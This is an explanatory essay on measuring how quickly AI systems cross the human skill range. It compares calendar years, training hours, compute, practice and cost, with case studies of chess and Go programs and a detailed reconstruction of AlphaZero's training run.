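# Measuring how fast AI crosses the human skill range: calendar time, training time and compute

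## What can "how fast did AI pass humans" mean?

Computer chess took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above that of the best human player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, took four hours to go from random moves to outplaying Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The first figure is the calendar time between two points in the history of computer chess, and the second is the running time of a single training run on some 5,000 specialised chips.

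Five years before the AI Impacts page on chess appeared, its main author, Katja Grace, asked in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) how long AI would need to get from a normal person's ability to Einstein's, and used chess as evidence. AI forecasters care about the answer because a slow crossing would give everyone years in which machines were visibly as good as an average worker but still worse than the best one. People have stated the speed of such a crossing in years of research, hours of training, arithmetic operations, the practice a human would need, and money, and the same crossing can look slow in one unit and fast in another.

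### The human range has two ends

The human range is the span of skill between a stated low human level, such as a beginner's, and the best human's. Anyone who quotes a crossing time has to name both levels, because people choose them differently from field to field. For chess, AI Impacts put the lower level at 800 points on the Elo rating scale and the upper level at 2882, the highest rating a human had reached. Its other case studies use different levels. Computers took three years to go from an untrained to a trained human's accuracy on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, according to AI Impacts (2020). They took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, and more than thirty to go from beginner to superhuman level in the board game Go.

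The three years AI took to cross the human range in image recognition aren't directly comparable to the 49 years it took in chess, because the two ranges start and end at different levels of skill. The ImageNet range starts with an untrained person, who has been looking at things like dogs and teapots since infancy, so it starts well above the level of a chess beginner. It ends with a trained person, who need not be the best in the world.

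The measured time depends on which start and end points are used. Grace's 2015 essay gave about four decades for chess because it used an endpoint of 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The later figure of 49 years ends in 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded every human's. AlphaZero's four hours cover a wider range of skill, from random play, which is worse than any beginner's, to passing Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person. AlphaZero therefore crossed the human range in less than four hours.

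Outside games, there is often no rating list. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay on how far AI might go once it matches top professionals, instead uses standard deviations, which measure spread around an average. In a profession of two million people whose ability follows a bell curve, the best member is about five standard deviations above the median. The essay also supposes an AI company whose median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field and whose few best researchers are 4.5 above it, so the gap from median to best inside the company is three. A forecast that AI will go "from median to best" in two years is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which population the median comes from.

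### Elo ratings

Chess has the best-documented scale of skill, which is one reason it recurs in this subject. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number whose only job is to predict results. The gap between two players' ratings gives the share of the available points that the stronger one should win, with one point for a win and half for a draw. The table that the international chess federation uses, in FIDE (2023), gives the stronger player 76% of the points when the gap is about 200. Over a hundred games that might mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. Rating programs commonly use a formula that yields nearly the same numbers:

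expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the gap in points. For D = 200 the formula gives 0.76, and for D = 400 it gives 0.91.

In the Elo system, the expected result depends only on the gap between two players' ratings, so a player rated 1200 should do as well against one rated 1000 as a 2800 does against a 2600. The range from 800 to 2882 is 2,082 points, or a little over ten steps of 200. A match between a beginner and the world champion could not measure it, because FIDE's table rounds the stronger player's expected score to 100% once the gap exceeds 735 points. It has to be measured through games with players of intermediate strength.

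Equal gaps in Elo mean equal odds, but they don't necessarily take equal effort to climb, for a person or a machine. Ratings are also less certain at the bottom of the range than at the top. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400, so the beginner's 800 is a rule of thumb, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its sources for the earliest programs' ratings are weak.

### Training runs and self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines training in its glossary as the process of repeatedly adjusting those weights using examples. A training run is one such process, from the starting weights to the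 finished ones.

A training run is a series of steps. At each step, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. AlphaZero's chess run had 700,000 steps, with 4,096 board positions in each batch, and the program passed Stockfish at around step 300,000. Researchers can save the network at any step and test it, so they can measure how skilled a system was after one hour of training or four.

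Many game programs learned from records of human games, but Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games. It learned by self-play, in which the current network chooses the moves for both sides and the finished games become its training material. After each game, the training program scores the result as a win, a draw or a loss. It then adjusts the weights so that the network predicts such results better and gives higher probability to the moves that the search favoured. The improved network plays the next games.

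### Counting the computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. Training a network consists almost entirely of these operations, so their total is a natural measure of a run's computation, or compute. People often write FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed, as FLOPS, and this is easy to confuse with the plural of FLOP. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states over AI, treats total FLOP as a stock and FLOP per second as a flow. A machine that performs one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) every second for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 86,400 petaFLOP in total.

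Developers rarely count operations one by one. Outsiders often multiply instead, as in the formula given in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022):

compute = training time in seconds × number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that it achieves in practice, and the paper gives 30% as a reasonable default. Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, train a network for ten days (864,000 seconds). At 30% utilisation, the estimated compute is about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true utilisation was 60%, this estimate is half the actual figure.

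Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, are the simpler stand-in for compute. The imaginary run above used 240,000 chip-hours, or about 27 chip-years (one chip running for a year is 8,760 chip-hours). Ten thousand chips running for a single day would also use 240,000 chip-hours, so duration alone reveals little about the size of a run. For this reason, *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about the training of language models, calls for reporting both the continuous duration and the hardware hours. It also calls for reporting the type of hardware, because a new chip can do many times as much arithmetic in an hour as an old one.

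Training budgets differ so widely that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and three OOMs are a factor of 1,000. A factor of four is about 0.6 OOMs, because 10^0.6 is roughly 4.

Effective compute adjusts the raw count for better methods. If a new training method reaches a given skill with a fifth of the FLOP that the old one needed, a run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24, the amount the old method would have needed. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the term this way. The figure depends on which old method serves as the reference and on the size of the run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with an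 older design called the LSTM. A Transformer run of 10^15 FLOP was equivalent to an LSTM run with 6.3 times as much compute, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP the ratio was 26. Unlike FLOP, which can in principle be counted, effective compute is always an estimate. The same essay collects published estimates of how much efficiency language models gain each year, which range from 1.1 times to 300 times.

### The five measures

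Human-equivalent experience and money are simpler measures. Human-equivalent experience is the time a person would need to play or read as much as a system did in training. AlphaZero generated 44 million games in its full nine-hour chess run, and dividing that total by an assumed human pace gives a number of years. The result depends on the assumed pace, since a person can play a game of chess in five minutes or five hours.

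The price of a training run also depends on accounting choices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) includes only the value that the chips lose during the run, and it prices chips that are a year old at the start at about 72% of what they cost. It also counts the final run, which produced the released system, separately from the experiments that led up to it.

| Measure | Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out | Question it suits |
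|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Years | The interval between the dates on which a field's best systems reached the lower and the upper end of the human range | How much labour, money and hardware went into those years | How long did people have between the first machine at beginner level and the first one above the best human? |
| Training time | Hours or days | Clock time within one run, up to a stated level of skill | The number of chips, and all the research before the run began | How soon after starting a run does a developer have a system at that level? |
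| Compute | FLOP, or chip-hours on a stated chip | The arithmetic performed in a run | The clock time, the quality of the method (unless the figure is effective compute) and usually the earlier experiments | How much bigger must a run be to reach a higher level? |
| Human-equivalent experience | Years of human play or reading | The games or text that the system learned from, at a human pace | The computation spent on each game or page, and whatever a person already knows | Does the system need more practice than a person does? |
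| Money | Dollars | The price of a run or of a whole project | The clock time and, where the price covers only the final run, experiments, failed runs and most of the staff's work | Who could afford to do this? |

Simple arithmetic links some rows of the table. Multiplying training time by the number of chips gives chip-hours. Multiplying chip-hours by a chip's actual speed gives FLOP, and multiplying them by the cost of a chip-hour gives dollars. But the inputs are less certain than they look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in regulation, notes that there is no standard method for measuring a model's training compute, and that people disagree over whether to include the further training a language model receives after its main run. The paper treats that later training as a small addition to the FLOP count, though it also cites estimates that improvements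 made after the main run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI later found too little public data on the compute used at that stage to estimate a trend.

Calendar time, unlike the other four measures, cannot be calculated from a record of the training run. To convert four hours on 5,000 chips into years of research, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly developers' budgets were growing and how quickly their methods were improving over that period.

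## How many years did the field take, and when does the clock start?

For every game it studied, AI Impacts picked a low human level and a high one, looked for the earliest program known to have played at each, and subtracted the first date from the second. The two programs don't have to be related. In chess, different people wrote them nearly half a century apart, for very different computers.

The clock therefore starts when any program first reaches the lower level. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this rule. The post doesn't count AlphaZero's hours of self-play as a crossing, because other chess and Go programs had reached the level of a weak human decades earlier. It grants, however, that the self-play result may be the better guide to how fast a far more powerful future AI would surpass people.

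The procedure needs only a ranking of players. It doesn't matter whether the step from 800 to 1000 Elo is as hard as the step from 2600 to 2800, because the procedure only subtracts one date from another. The dates are the least reliable part, since programs have often gone years without playing people of known strength.

### Chess, 1957 to 2006

For the start of the chess range, AI Impacts relied on an unsourced graph in *Robot* (1999), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The graph places a machine at about 800 Elo in 1957. The machine was probably the Bernstein program, the first complete chess program according to the Chess Programming Wiki. If so, computers played like human beginners as soon as they could play a whole game. Another unsourced graph, by L. Stephen Coles, has a machine above 1000 in about 1950, seven years before the first complete program.

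AI Impacts preferred Moravec partly because he seemed more reliable and partly because his later start gives a shorter crossing. It wanted any error to make the human range look narrow. But if the 1957 program really played worse than 800, the crossing started later and 49 years is too long, which makes the range look wider than it is. Starting ten years later would shorten the 49 years by about a fifth.

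There is much better evidence for the end date. In 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above both Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest rating any person had reached by then, and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Human and computer ratings come from separate lists, and Elo only measures differences between players connected by games, so the comparison assumes that 2900 means the same thing on both. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the same Swedish list, dates the overtaking to 2005, with the program Shredder 9. Programs on ordinary desktop computers also won matches decisively in 2005 and 2006, the second against the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. The end date is probably right to within a year or two.

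AI Impacts did not use 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* records that match as the first a computer won against a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls, but the score was only 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue took 58% of the points, which would imply a lead of about 58 Elo points over a long series but implies very little over six games. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, the score would have been reversed.

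### Go, before 1987 to 2017

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places on the board before the game begins. Professional ranks are much closer together in strength.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the lower end of the range only as "before 1987". Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but Grace did not know how well it played. For the following years she used a graph from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which draws on a Go wiki and on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and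 so had no ratings. The crossing took at least 30 years, since it began no later than 1987. If Zobrist's program already played like a beginner, it took 49 years, the same as in chess.

"Beginner" is also a loose word. By the early 1980s a program by the computer scientist Bruce Wilcox had beaten a human beginner despite giving a nine-stone handicap. Yet by some accounts beginners could beat the best programs of the 1980s and 1990s. Both can be true if one beginner has just learned the rules and the other has played for a few months.

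Public games between people and programs are firmer evidence, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots them by date. It includes a game only if a leading program played it on a full-sized board against a person of known rating, with a known handicap of fewer than 18 stones. A program that needs a nine-stone handicap to play evenly against a 1-dan amateur is about nine ranks weaker than the amateur. The graph has points only for years in which someone staged a game.

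For the upper end, Grace began with May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games can't settle who is stronger, so she also used DeepMind's October 2017 announcement that a new version had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won at least 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, it was at most 363 Elo points behind him. The new version was 363 points ahead of the May version, which would make it at least Ke Jie's equal.

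This assumes that a lead in games between programs carries over to games against people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that it fully does. In a written exchange about AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that self-play systematically exaggerates Elo gaps at the upper end. But Grace's conclusion would hold even if the gap were exaggerated a good deal. If the real gap was as small as 200 points, the May version would have needed to win only 24% of its games against Ke Jie, whom it had just beaten.

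### How the endpoints change the answer

Both crossings start from something close to an untrained adult who knows little beyond the rules. They are shorter if they start from a club player. The Swedish chess list begins in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, rated 1631 Elo, compared with 1500 for the average player in the source AI Impacts used for human levels. Shredder 9, which ends this crossing, came 21 years after the Novag. The crossing took at least that long, because programs from before the list began may have been as strong as the Novag.

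The range is wider for Go. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives twenty years for programs to go from losing to children, even with heavy handicaps in their favor, to beating everyone, and six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating the world's best. The second period was closer to five months, and it is short because it starts so near the top of the human range. AlphaGo won all five games against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, four games to one in March 2016.

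A strong amateur is a more useful lower end for the range. Christiano put the best Go programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan, so the crossing took five years, ending in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI progress to come in much larger jumps than Christiano does, suspected that the 2012 figure rested on narrow conditions such as timed matches. There is some evidence for this, since Zen, a leading program, reached 5 dan on an internet Go server in 2011 by playing at 15 seconds a move, which probably favors a computer. But in 2012 Zen also beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the highest rank, with a handicap of four stones, so it can't have been very far below the level Christiano gave.

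| Game | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, about 800 Elo (1957) | Program's rating above every human's (2006) | 49 |
| Chess | Beginner, about 800 Elo (1957) | First match win over a reigning champion (1997) | 40 |
| Chess | Slightly above the average player, 1631 Elo (1984 or earlier) | Program's rating above human level (2005) | At least 21 |
| Chess | Slightly above the average player, 1631 Elo (1984 or earlier) | First match win over a reigning champion (1997) | At least 13 |
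| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Win over the top-ranked player (2017) | More than 30 |
| Go | Strong amateur, 4 to 5 dan (2012) | Win over the top-ranked player (2017) | 5 |
| Go | First win over a professional (October 2015) | Win over Lee Sedol (March 2016) | 0.4 |

Other games have the same problem. In draughts, AI Impacts counted over 30 years from beginner to superhuman. Its earlier page, *The range of human intelligence*, gives about forty years, even though it starts from a higher level. It counts from 1952, when a program could already challenge a respectable amateur, to 1994, when Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history. Grace's 2015 essay gives about two decades for backgammon.

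In poker, the lower end of the human range may be impossible to date. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a study that applied the AI Impacts template to new fields, reports that developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs. For limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the study could only start the clock in 1997, when a program called Loki played better than average. It stopped the clock 18 years later, in 2015, when Cepheus became effectively unbeatable. But an unbeatable program is well beyond the best human. Polaris, a program from 2007, was the first to defeat a group of professionals by a statistically meaningful margin, and stopping there gives about ten years.

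For ImageNet, the photograph-sorting test, the same study set the beginner level at about twice the human error rate and the superhuman level at half the human rate. Programs went from the first level to the second between 2013 and 2017. That is four years, compared with AI Impacts' three, but neither level matches the score of any person who took the test.

### The range among people who have all trained

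A comment on the LessWrong post *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* argues for a much narrower human range, because most of the distance from a Go beginner to a champion comes from practice. The play of someone who has never studied the game is a poor guide to how well they could play after ten years of study. The commenter is probably Christiano, since a reply in the same thread credits "Paul" with another of the commenter's estimates.

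Another reader had asked how long a future AI would take to cross the human range, with Go as the precedent. The comment's answer was that Go took decades only if the range includes people who don't play. If the question is how good each person would be "if they trained extensively at Go", the range shrinks. The commenter guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan with practice, and that about ten stones separate an unusually bad trained player from the best one. (The comment also converts the ten stones into a factor of about 1,000 in model size.)

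The full amateur scale from 30 kyu to 7 dan has 36 steps, so ten stones is a little over a quarter of it. Christiano's estimates in the exchange with Yudkowsky can be used to work out how long programs took to cross those ten stones. He estimated that programs gained about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015. He also placed the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui 4 to 5 stones above the best programs of 2012 and within 1 or 2 stones of the best humans. The best human was therefore 5 to 7 stones above the 2012 programs, and a player ten stones below the best human was 3 to 5 stones below those programs. At one stone a year, programs passed that player between 2007 and 2009. Counting to 2017, the crossing took eight to ten years, about a third of the time that Grace found for the wider range.

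This figure depends on a guess about how good ordinary people would become at Go after ten years of training, which nobody has tested on a random sample of adults. It also depends on treating stones as roughly equal steps. Yudkowsky objected to stones for this reason and suspected that someone had picked the unit in hindsight because it made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that he was using a stone to mean a fixed number of Elo points and that the graph he had in mind predated AlphaGo.

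The right range depends on the comparison. A forecast of when AI will overtake accountants or chemists needs the narrower range among trained people, because everyone in those professions has trained. AI Impacts similarly conceded that general intelligence might behave differently from board games because training makes less difference to it. But it also cited evidence that trained people differ widely. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. However, we can't tell from a tenfold difference in people's output how many years of AI development it would take to cover that range.

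### What the years contain

The 49 years in chess combine several kinds of progress, including faster hardware and better programs. The Novag machine of 1984 ran at 4 MHz and Shredder 9 ran at 1,200 MHz in 2005, a 300-fold increase in clock speed over the period in which programs crossed the upper half of the human range. Grace found that in the areas she examined, gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Hardware would then account for between half and two thirds of the total gain.

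Hardware accounted for a smaller share of progress in a later chess experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The tester gave Stockfish 3, the 2013 version, eight times as much compute, which is about what eight years of newer processors provided at a similar price. This closed 189 Elo points of the gap to Stockfish 13. The whole gap was estimated at 379 or 631 points, so the extra compute explained 50% or 30% of the progress, and the tester credited the rest to better algorithms. Programs had already passed the best humans before those eight years, so the shares may have been different within the human range.

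Spending and staffing also vary from year to year. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 chips that IBM designed for chess, while the programs that passed the human record in 2005 and 2006 ran on ordinary processors. Some of the gap between 1997 and 2006 is therefore the time cheap computers took to catch up with an expensive one.

Few people worked on computer Go for most of its history. Christiano argued that DeepMind could make so much progress because there had been "extremely little investment" before it arrived, and that even AlphaGo's prototype involved far more engineering effort than any earlier attempt. According to the LessWrong comment, Go's final stretch went quickly mostly because research effort increased rapidly, and companies won't be able to increase spending on general AI so steeply near human level because they will already be spending so much. The final stretch would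 then take longer for general AI than it did for Go.

A field's calendar time can include years with hardly any work. In poker, the first serious program, Michael Caro's ORAC, appeared in 1983, and the next notable one, Loki, appeared in 1997. A count that starts with ORAC treats those 14 quiet years the same as the busy ones that followed, so the total doesn't show how fast a well-funded team would have made the same progress.

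### How much warning people had

Calendar time measures how long people could have seen machines coming, whatever caused the delay. For this purpose, the lower end of the human range should be the skill level at which people would have taken notice. The first Swedish chess list, in 1984, included a machine rated above the average player, 13 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. People who followed Go programs on internet servers saw the first 5-dan program four or five years before Lee Sedol's defeat.

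People who were waiting for a program to beat a professional had much less time. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's October 2015 games against Fan Hui private until it published its paper on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol began on 9 March.

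## What happened during AlphaZero's four hours?

DeepMind published enough about AlphaZero's 2017 chess training run for outsiders to estimate how long each stage took and how much hardware it needed. The run gave no new warning about chess, because chess programs had already been stronger than every human for more than a decade.

### The training loop

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and +1. The value estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win). The network's weights start as random numbers, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

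To choose a move in self-play, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't visited yet. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program uses the estimate to update the average value of every move along the line. If the line ends in checkmate or a draw, the program uses the actual result instead.

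At each position along the line, the program has to pick a move to follow. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a smaller system of the same type, which picks the move with the highest value of

Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value found for the move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with P = 0.4, 60 visits and Q = 0.10 scores about 0.20. A move with P = 0.1, 4 visits and Q = 0.12 scores 0.42, so the next simulation follows the second move, even though the network gave the first a higher probability.

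After 800 simulations, the program has a visit count for each move. These counts are usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities because the search also covers the opponent's replies. In Braun's example, the network gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply, and most of the later visits go to a safer move. The program picks its move at random in proportion to the counts, which keeps the games varied.

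Each training example from a finished game contains the search's share of visits for each move (π) and the final result (z). The training program adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's value, p is its probability for each move and θ stands for the weights. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visits. The third is a penalty on large weights.

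In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) retrained the system to study what it learned and described the loop in more detail. Self-play switched to the newest network after every 1,000 training steps, which took about 46 seconds at the pace of the original run. The training program drew its examples from the latest million positions. AlphaZero adopted each new network without testing it against the old one, whereas AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Go purely from self-play, adopted a new network only if it beat the old one by a margin of 55%.

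McGrath and colleagues also tested when the network learned concepts that human players use. Many appeared at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing quickly. At first, its evaluation of positions depended mostly on material, meaning the pieces each side still had. King safety and mobility began to matter much later. A second training run developed in nearly the same way.

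AlphaZero played games and trained on them at the same time. In the original run, 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks) generated the games, and 64 second-generation TPUs adjusted the weights.

### The milestones in the two papers

DeepMind trained separate copies of AlphaZero on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported when each copy overtook a strong existing program: Stockfish in chess, the 2017 computer champion Elmo in shogi, and AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, in Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* in December 2018. Each training run lasted 700,000 steps in both versions.

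| Game | Program passed | Preprint (2017) | *Science* (2018) | Full run, preprint | Full run, *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours, step 300,000 | 4 hours, step 300,000 | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours, step 110,000 | 2 hours, step 110,000 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours, step 165,000 | 30 hours, step 74,000 | 34 hours | 13 days |

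The chess and shogi times barely changed in the *Science* version, but it lists 16 second-generation TPUs for adjusting the weights instead of 64. Either the figure of 64 was wrong or DeepMind repeated the runs with a quarter of the training chips in about the same time. If DeepMind repeated the runs, the chips that played the games must have limited the speed of training.

The Go figures differ so much that they almost certainly come from a new run. In the newer figures, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many steps but needed nearly four times as many hours, because each step took about 1.6 seconds instead of 0.17. DeepMind has replaced the eight-hour figure, though it is still the more familiar one.

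According to a footnote to the preprint's eight-hour figure for AlphaZero on Go, DeepMind ultimately trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero for 100 times as long. That is about 33 days, close to the 40 days (3.1 million steps) that the *Science* version gives for AlphaGo Zero. But the *Science* version also gives 13 days for AlphaZero's Go training, and 40 days is only about three times as long.

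### Four hours in chip-years

Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or about 2.3 TPU-years. José Camacho-Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, made a similar calculation in December 2017. The Register's *Checkmate* reported his result as roughly two years of training time per TPU. Each TPU worked for only four hours, so the figure makes sense only as the time one TPU would have needed to do all the work alone. It also covers only the training up to the point when AlphaZero passed Stockfish, since the full nine-hour run comes to about five TPU-years.

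| Milestone | Hours | Chip-hours | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shogi: passed Elmo | 2 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Chess: passed Stockfish | 4 | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Chess: full run | 9 | 45,000 | 5.1 |
| Go: passed AlphaGo Lee (preprint) | 8 | 40,000 | 4.6 |
| Go: passed AlphaGo Lee (*Science*) | 30 | 150,000 | 17 |
| Go: full run (*Science*) | 312 | 1,560,000 | 178 |

These sums count only the chips that played the games. Including the 64 chips that adjusted the weights would raise the number of chips by about 1%, but those chips were a newer generation and probably did a larger share of the arithmetic. The sums also leave out the ordinary processors that worked alongside the TPUs, and the earlier work of tuning AlphaGo Zero's settings, most of which AlphaZero reused.

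In self-play, AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds to run the 800 simulations for each move, or 20,000 simulations a second. In matches against Stockfish, it searched 80,000 positions a second on four TPUs, which is also 20,000 per chip, so the 40 milliseconds looks like the work of one chip. The full nine-hour run produced 44 million games on 5,000 chips, which is 8,800 games per chip, or one every 3.7 seconds. At 40 milliseconds a move, that is enough time for about 92 moves, or 46 by each side, a plausible length for a chess game. The chips must therefore have been busy for nearly the whole nine hours, so chip-hours are a fair measure of the work they did.

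Chip-hours are less useful for comparing AlphaZero with newer systems. Braun trained his chess program from random weights for 2.5 days on eight GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI developers use. That is 480 chip-hours, about a fortieth of what AlphaZero used to pass Stockfish, although the run lasted 15 times as long. It needed 3.25 million finished games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. Braun had newer chips and could use methods that other researchers had developed since 2017, and the two programs never played each other, so the ratio of chip-hours doesn't measure how much more efficient his system was. (The next section explains how adding chips shortens a run.)

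### How long the human part lasted

AlphaZero passed the best human players well before it passed Stockfish. Bratko (2018), in *AlphaZero*, estimated from the preprint's graph of Elo ratings that the system reached the strength of the best human players after about 110,000 steps, which took about an hour and a half and 6.9 million games of self-play. On the same 5,000 chips, that is about 7,500 chip-hours, or 0.9 chip-years.

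AlphaZero therefore spent about two and a half of its four hours improving beyond the level of any human. It crossed the human range in less than the remaining hour and a half, since it began below a beginner's level.

The four-hour figure for passing Stockfish is much more reliable than the hour-and-a-half figure for matching the best human. AlphaZero and Stockfish played each other during the tests, so that result doesn't depend on an outside rating scale. No human took part, so estimating when AlphaZero matched the best human means comparing a human rating with a graph of computer ratings, which are on a different scale.

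Silver and colleagues rated successive versions of AlphaZero by having them play each other and Stockfish at one second a move. They set the scale using a published rating for Stockfish. Such ratings may be lower than human ratings for the same strength. In *CCRL scaling versus human player*, a 2019 discussion on a computer-chess forum, one participant thought that a program rated 2800 on CCRL, a widely used list of chess programs, should be rated above 2800 on FIDE's scale. Another agreed that the list was conservative by FIDE's standards. If the Stockfish rating DeepMind used was similarly conservative, AlphaZero passed the best human somewhat before step 110,000.

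The preprint's formula for the scale has the constant e where the usual Elo formula has 10. As printed, the formula implies that a player 200 points ahead would win 62% of the time instead of 76%. This is probably a misprint, since Silver and colleagues calculated the ratings with BayesElo, a standard program.

Draws also distort the top of the chess scale. In the preprint's 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games, a lead of only 100 Elo points. In shogi, where draws are rare, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400 points. A blog post about the preprint, *truth from zero* (2017), estimates that if a weaker program can draw just 2 or 3 games in every 20, the stronger one's rating can't rise above about 3500 to 3600. The preprint also acknowledges that draws compress the scale. The chess curve would therefore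 flatten near the top even if AlphaZero kept improving at the same rate.

A within-run curve plots skill against the time or compute used so far in one run. Its shape depends partly on the developers' choices, including the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. McGrath and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value after 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps. Cuts like these often produce a quick gain in skill. Silver and colleagues cut the rate three times. If their first two cuts came at the same steps as McGrath and colleagues' first two, AlphaZero reached the best human's level just after the first and passed Stockfish at about the time of the second, and a different schedule might have moved both milestones.

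This doesn't mean that the original result was a fluke. Silver and colleagues report in *Science* that all of their independent runs performed similarly.

### Four chips to play a match

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on more than 5,000 chips, but in its matches the program ran on a single machine with four first-generation TPUs. In *AlphaZero* (2018), DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues described a first-generation TPU as roughly similar to the Titan V, a graphics card on general sale, in its speed at running a trained network. By that comparison, the finished program ran on the equivalent of about four graphics cards.

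Some critics, including Camacho-Collados, thought it was unfair to match AlphaZero on four TPUs against Stockfish on an ordinary computer. The playing hardware doesn't change the 20,000 chip-hours of training, but it does affect the four hours. In the tests, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at step 300,000, and it would have done so later if Stockfish had run on a faster computer.

In the *Science* matches, Stockfish had 44 processor cores, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, instead of the preprint's fixed one minute per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. Its lead was about 50 Elo points, half its lead in the preprint. It also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. These matches used the fully trained network, so they can't show how a longer time limit or a different computer would have changed the result at the four-hour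 mark.

Programs play much stronger chess when they search more before each move. AlphaZero searched about 800 positions per move in training and about 4.8 million in a one-minute match move, 6,000 times as many. Braun measured the effect of search on his own finished network by testing it against Stockfish 13 with a fixed limit on Stockfish's search. The network rated 1,658 on his scale without any search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, and 3,251 with 100,000.

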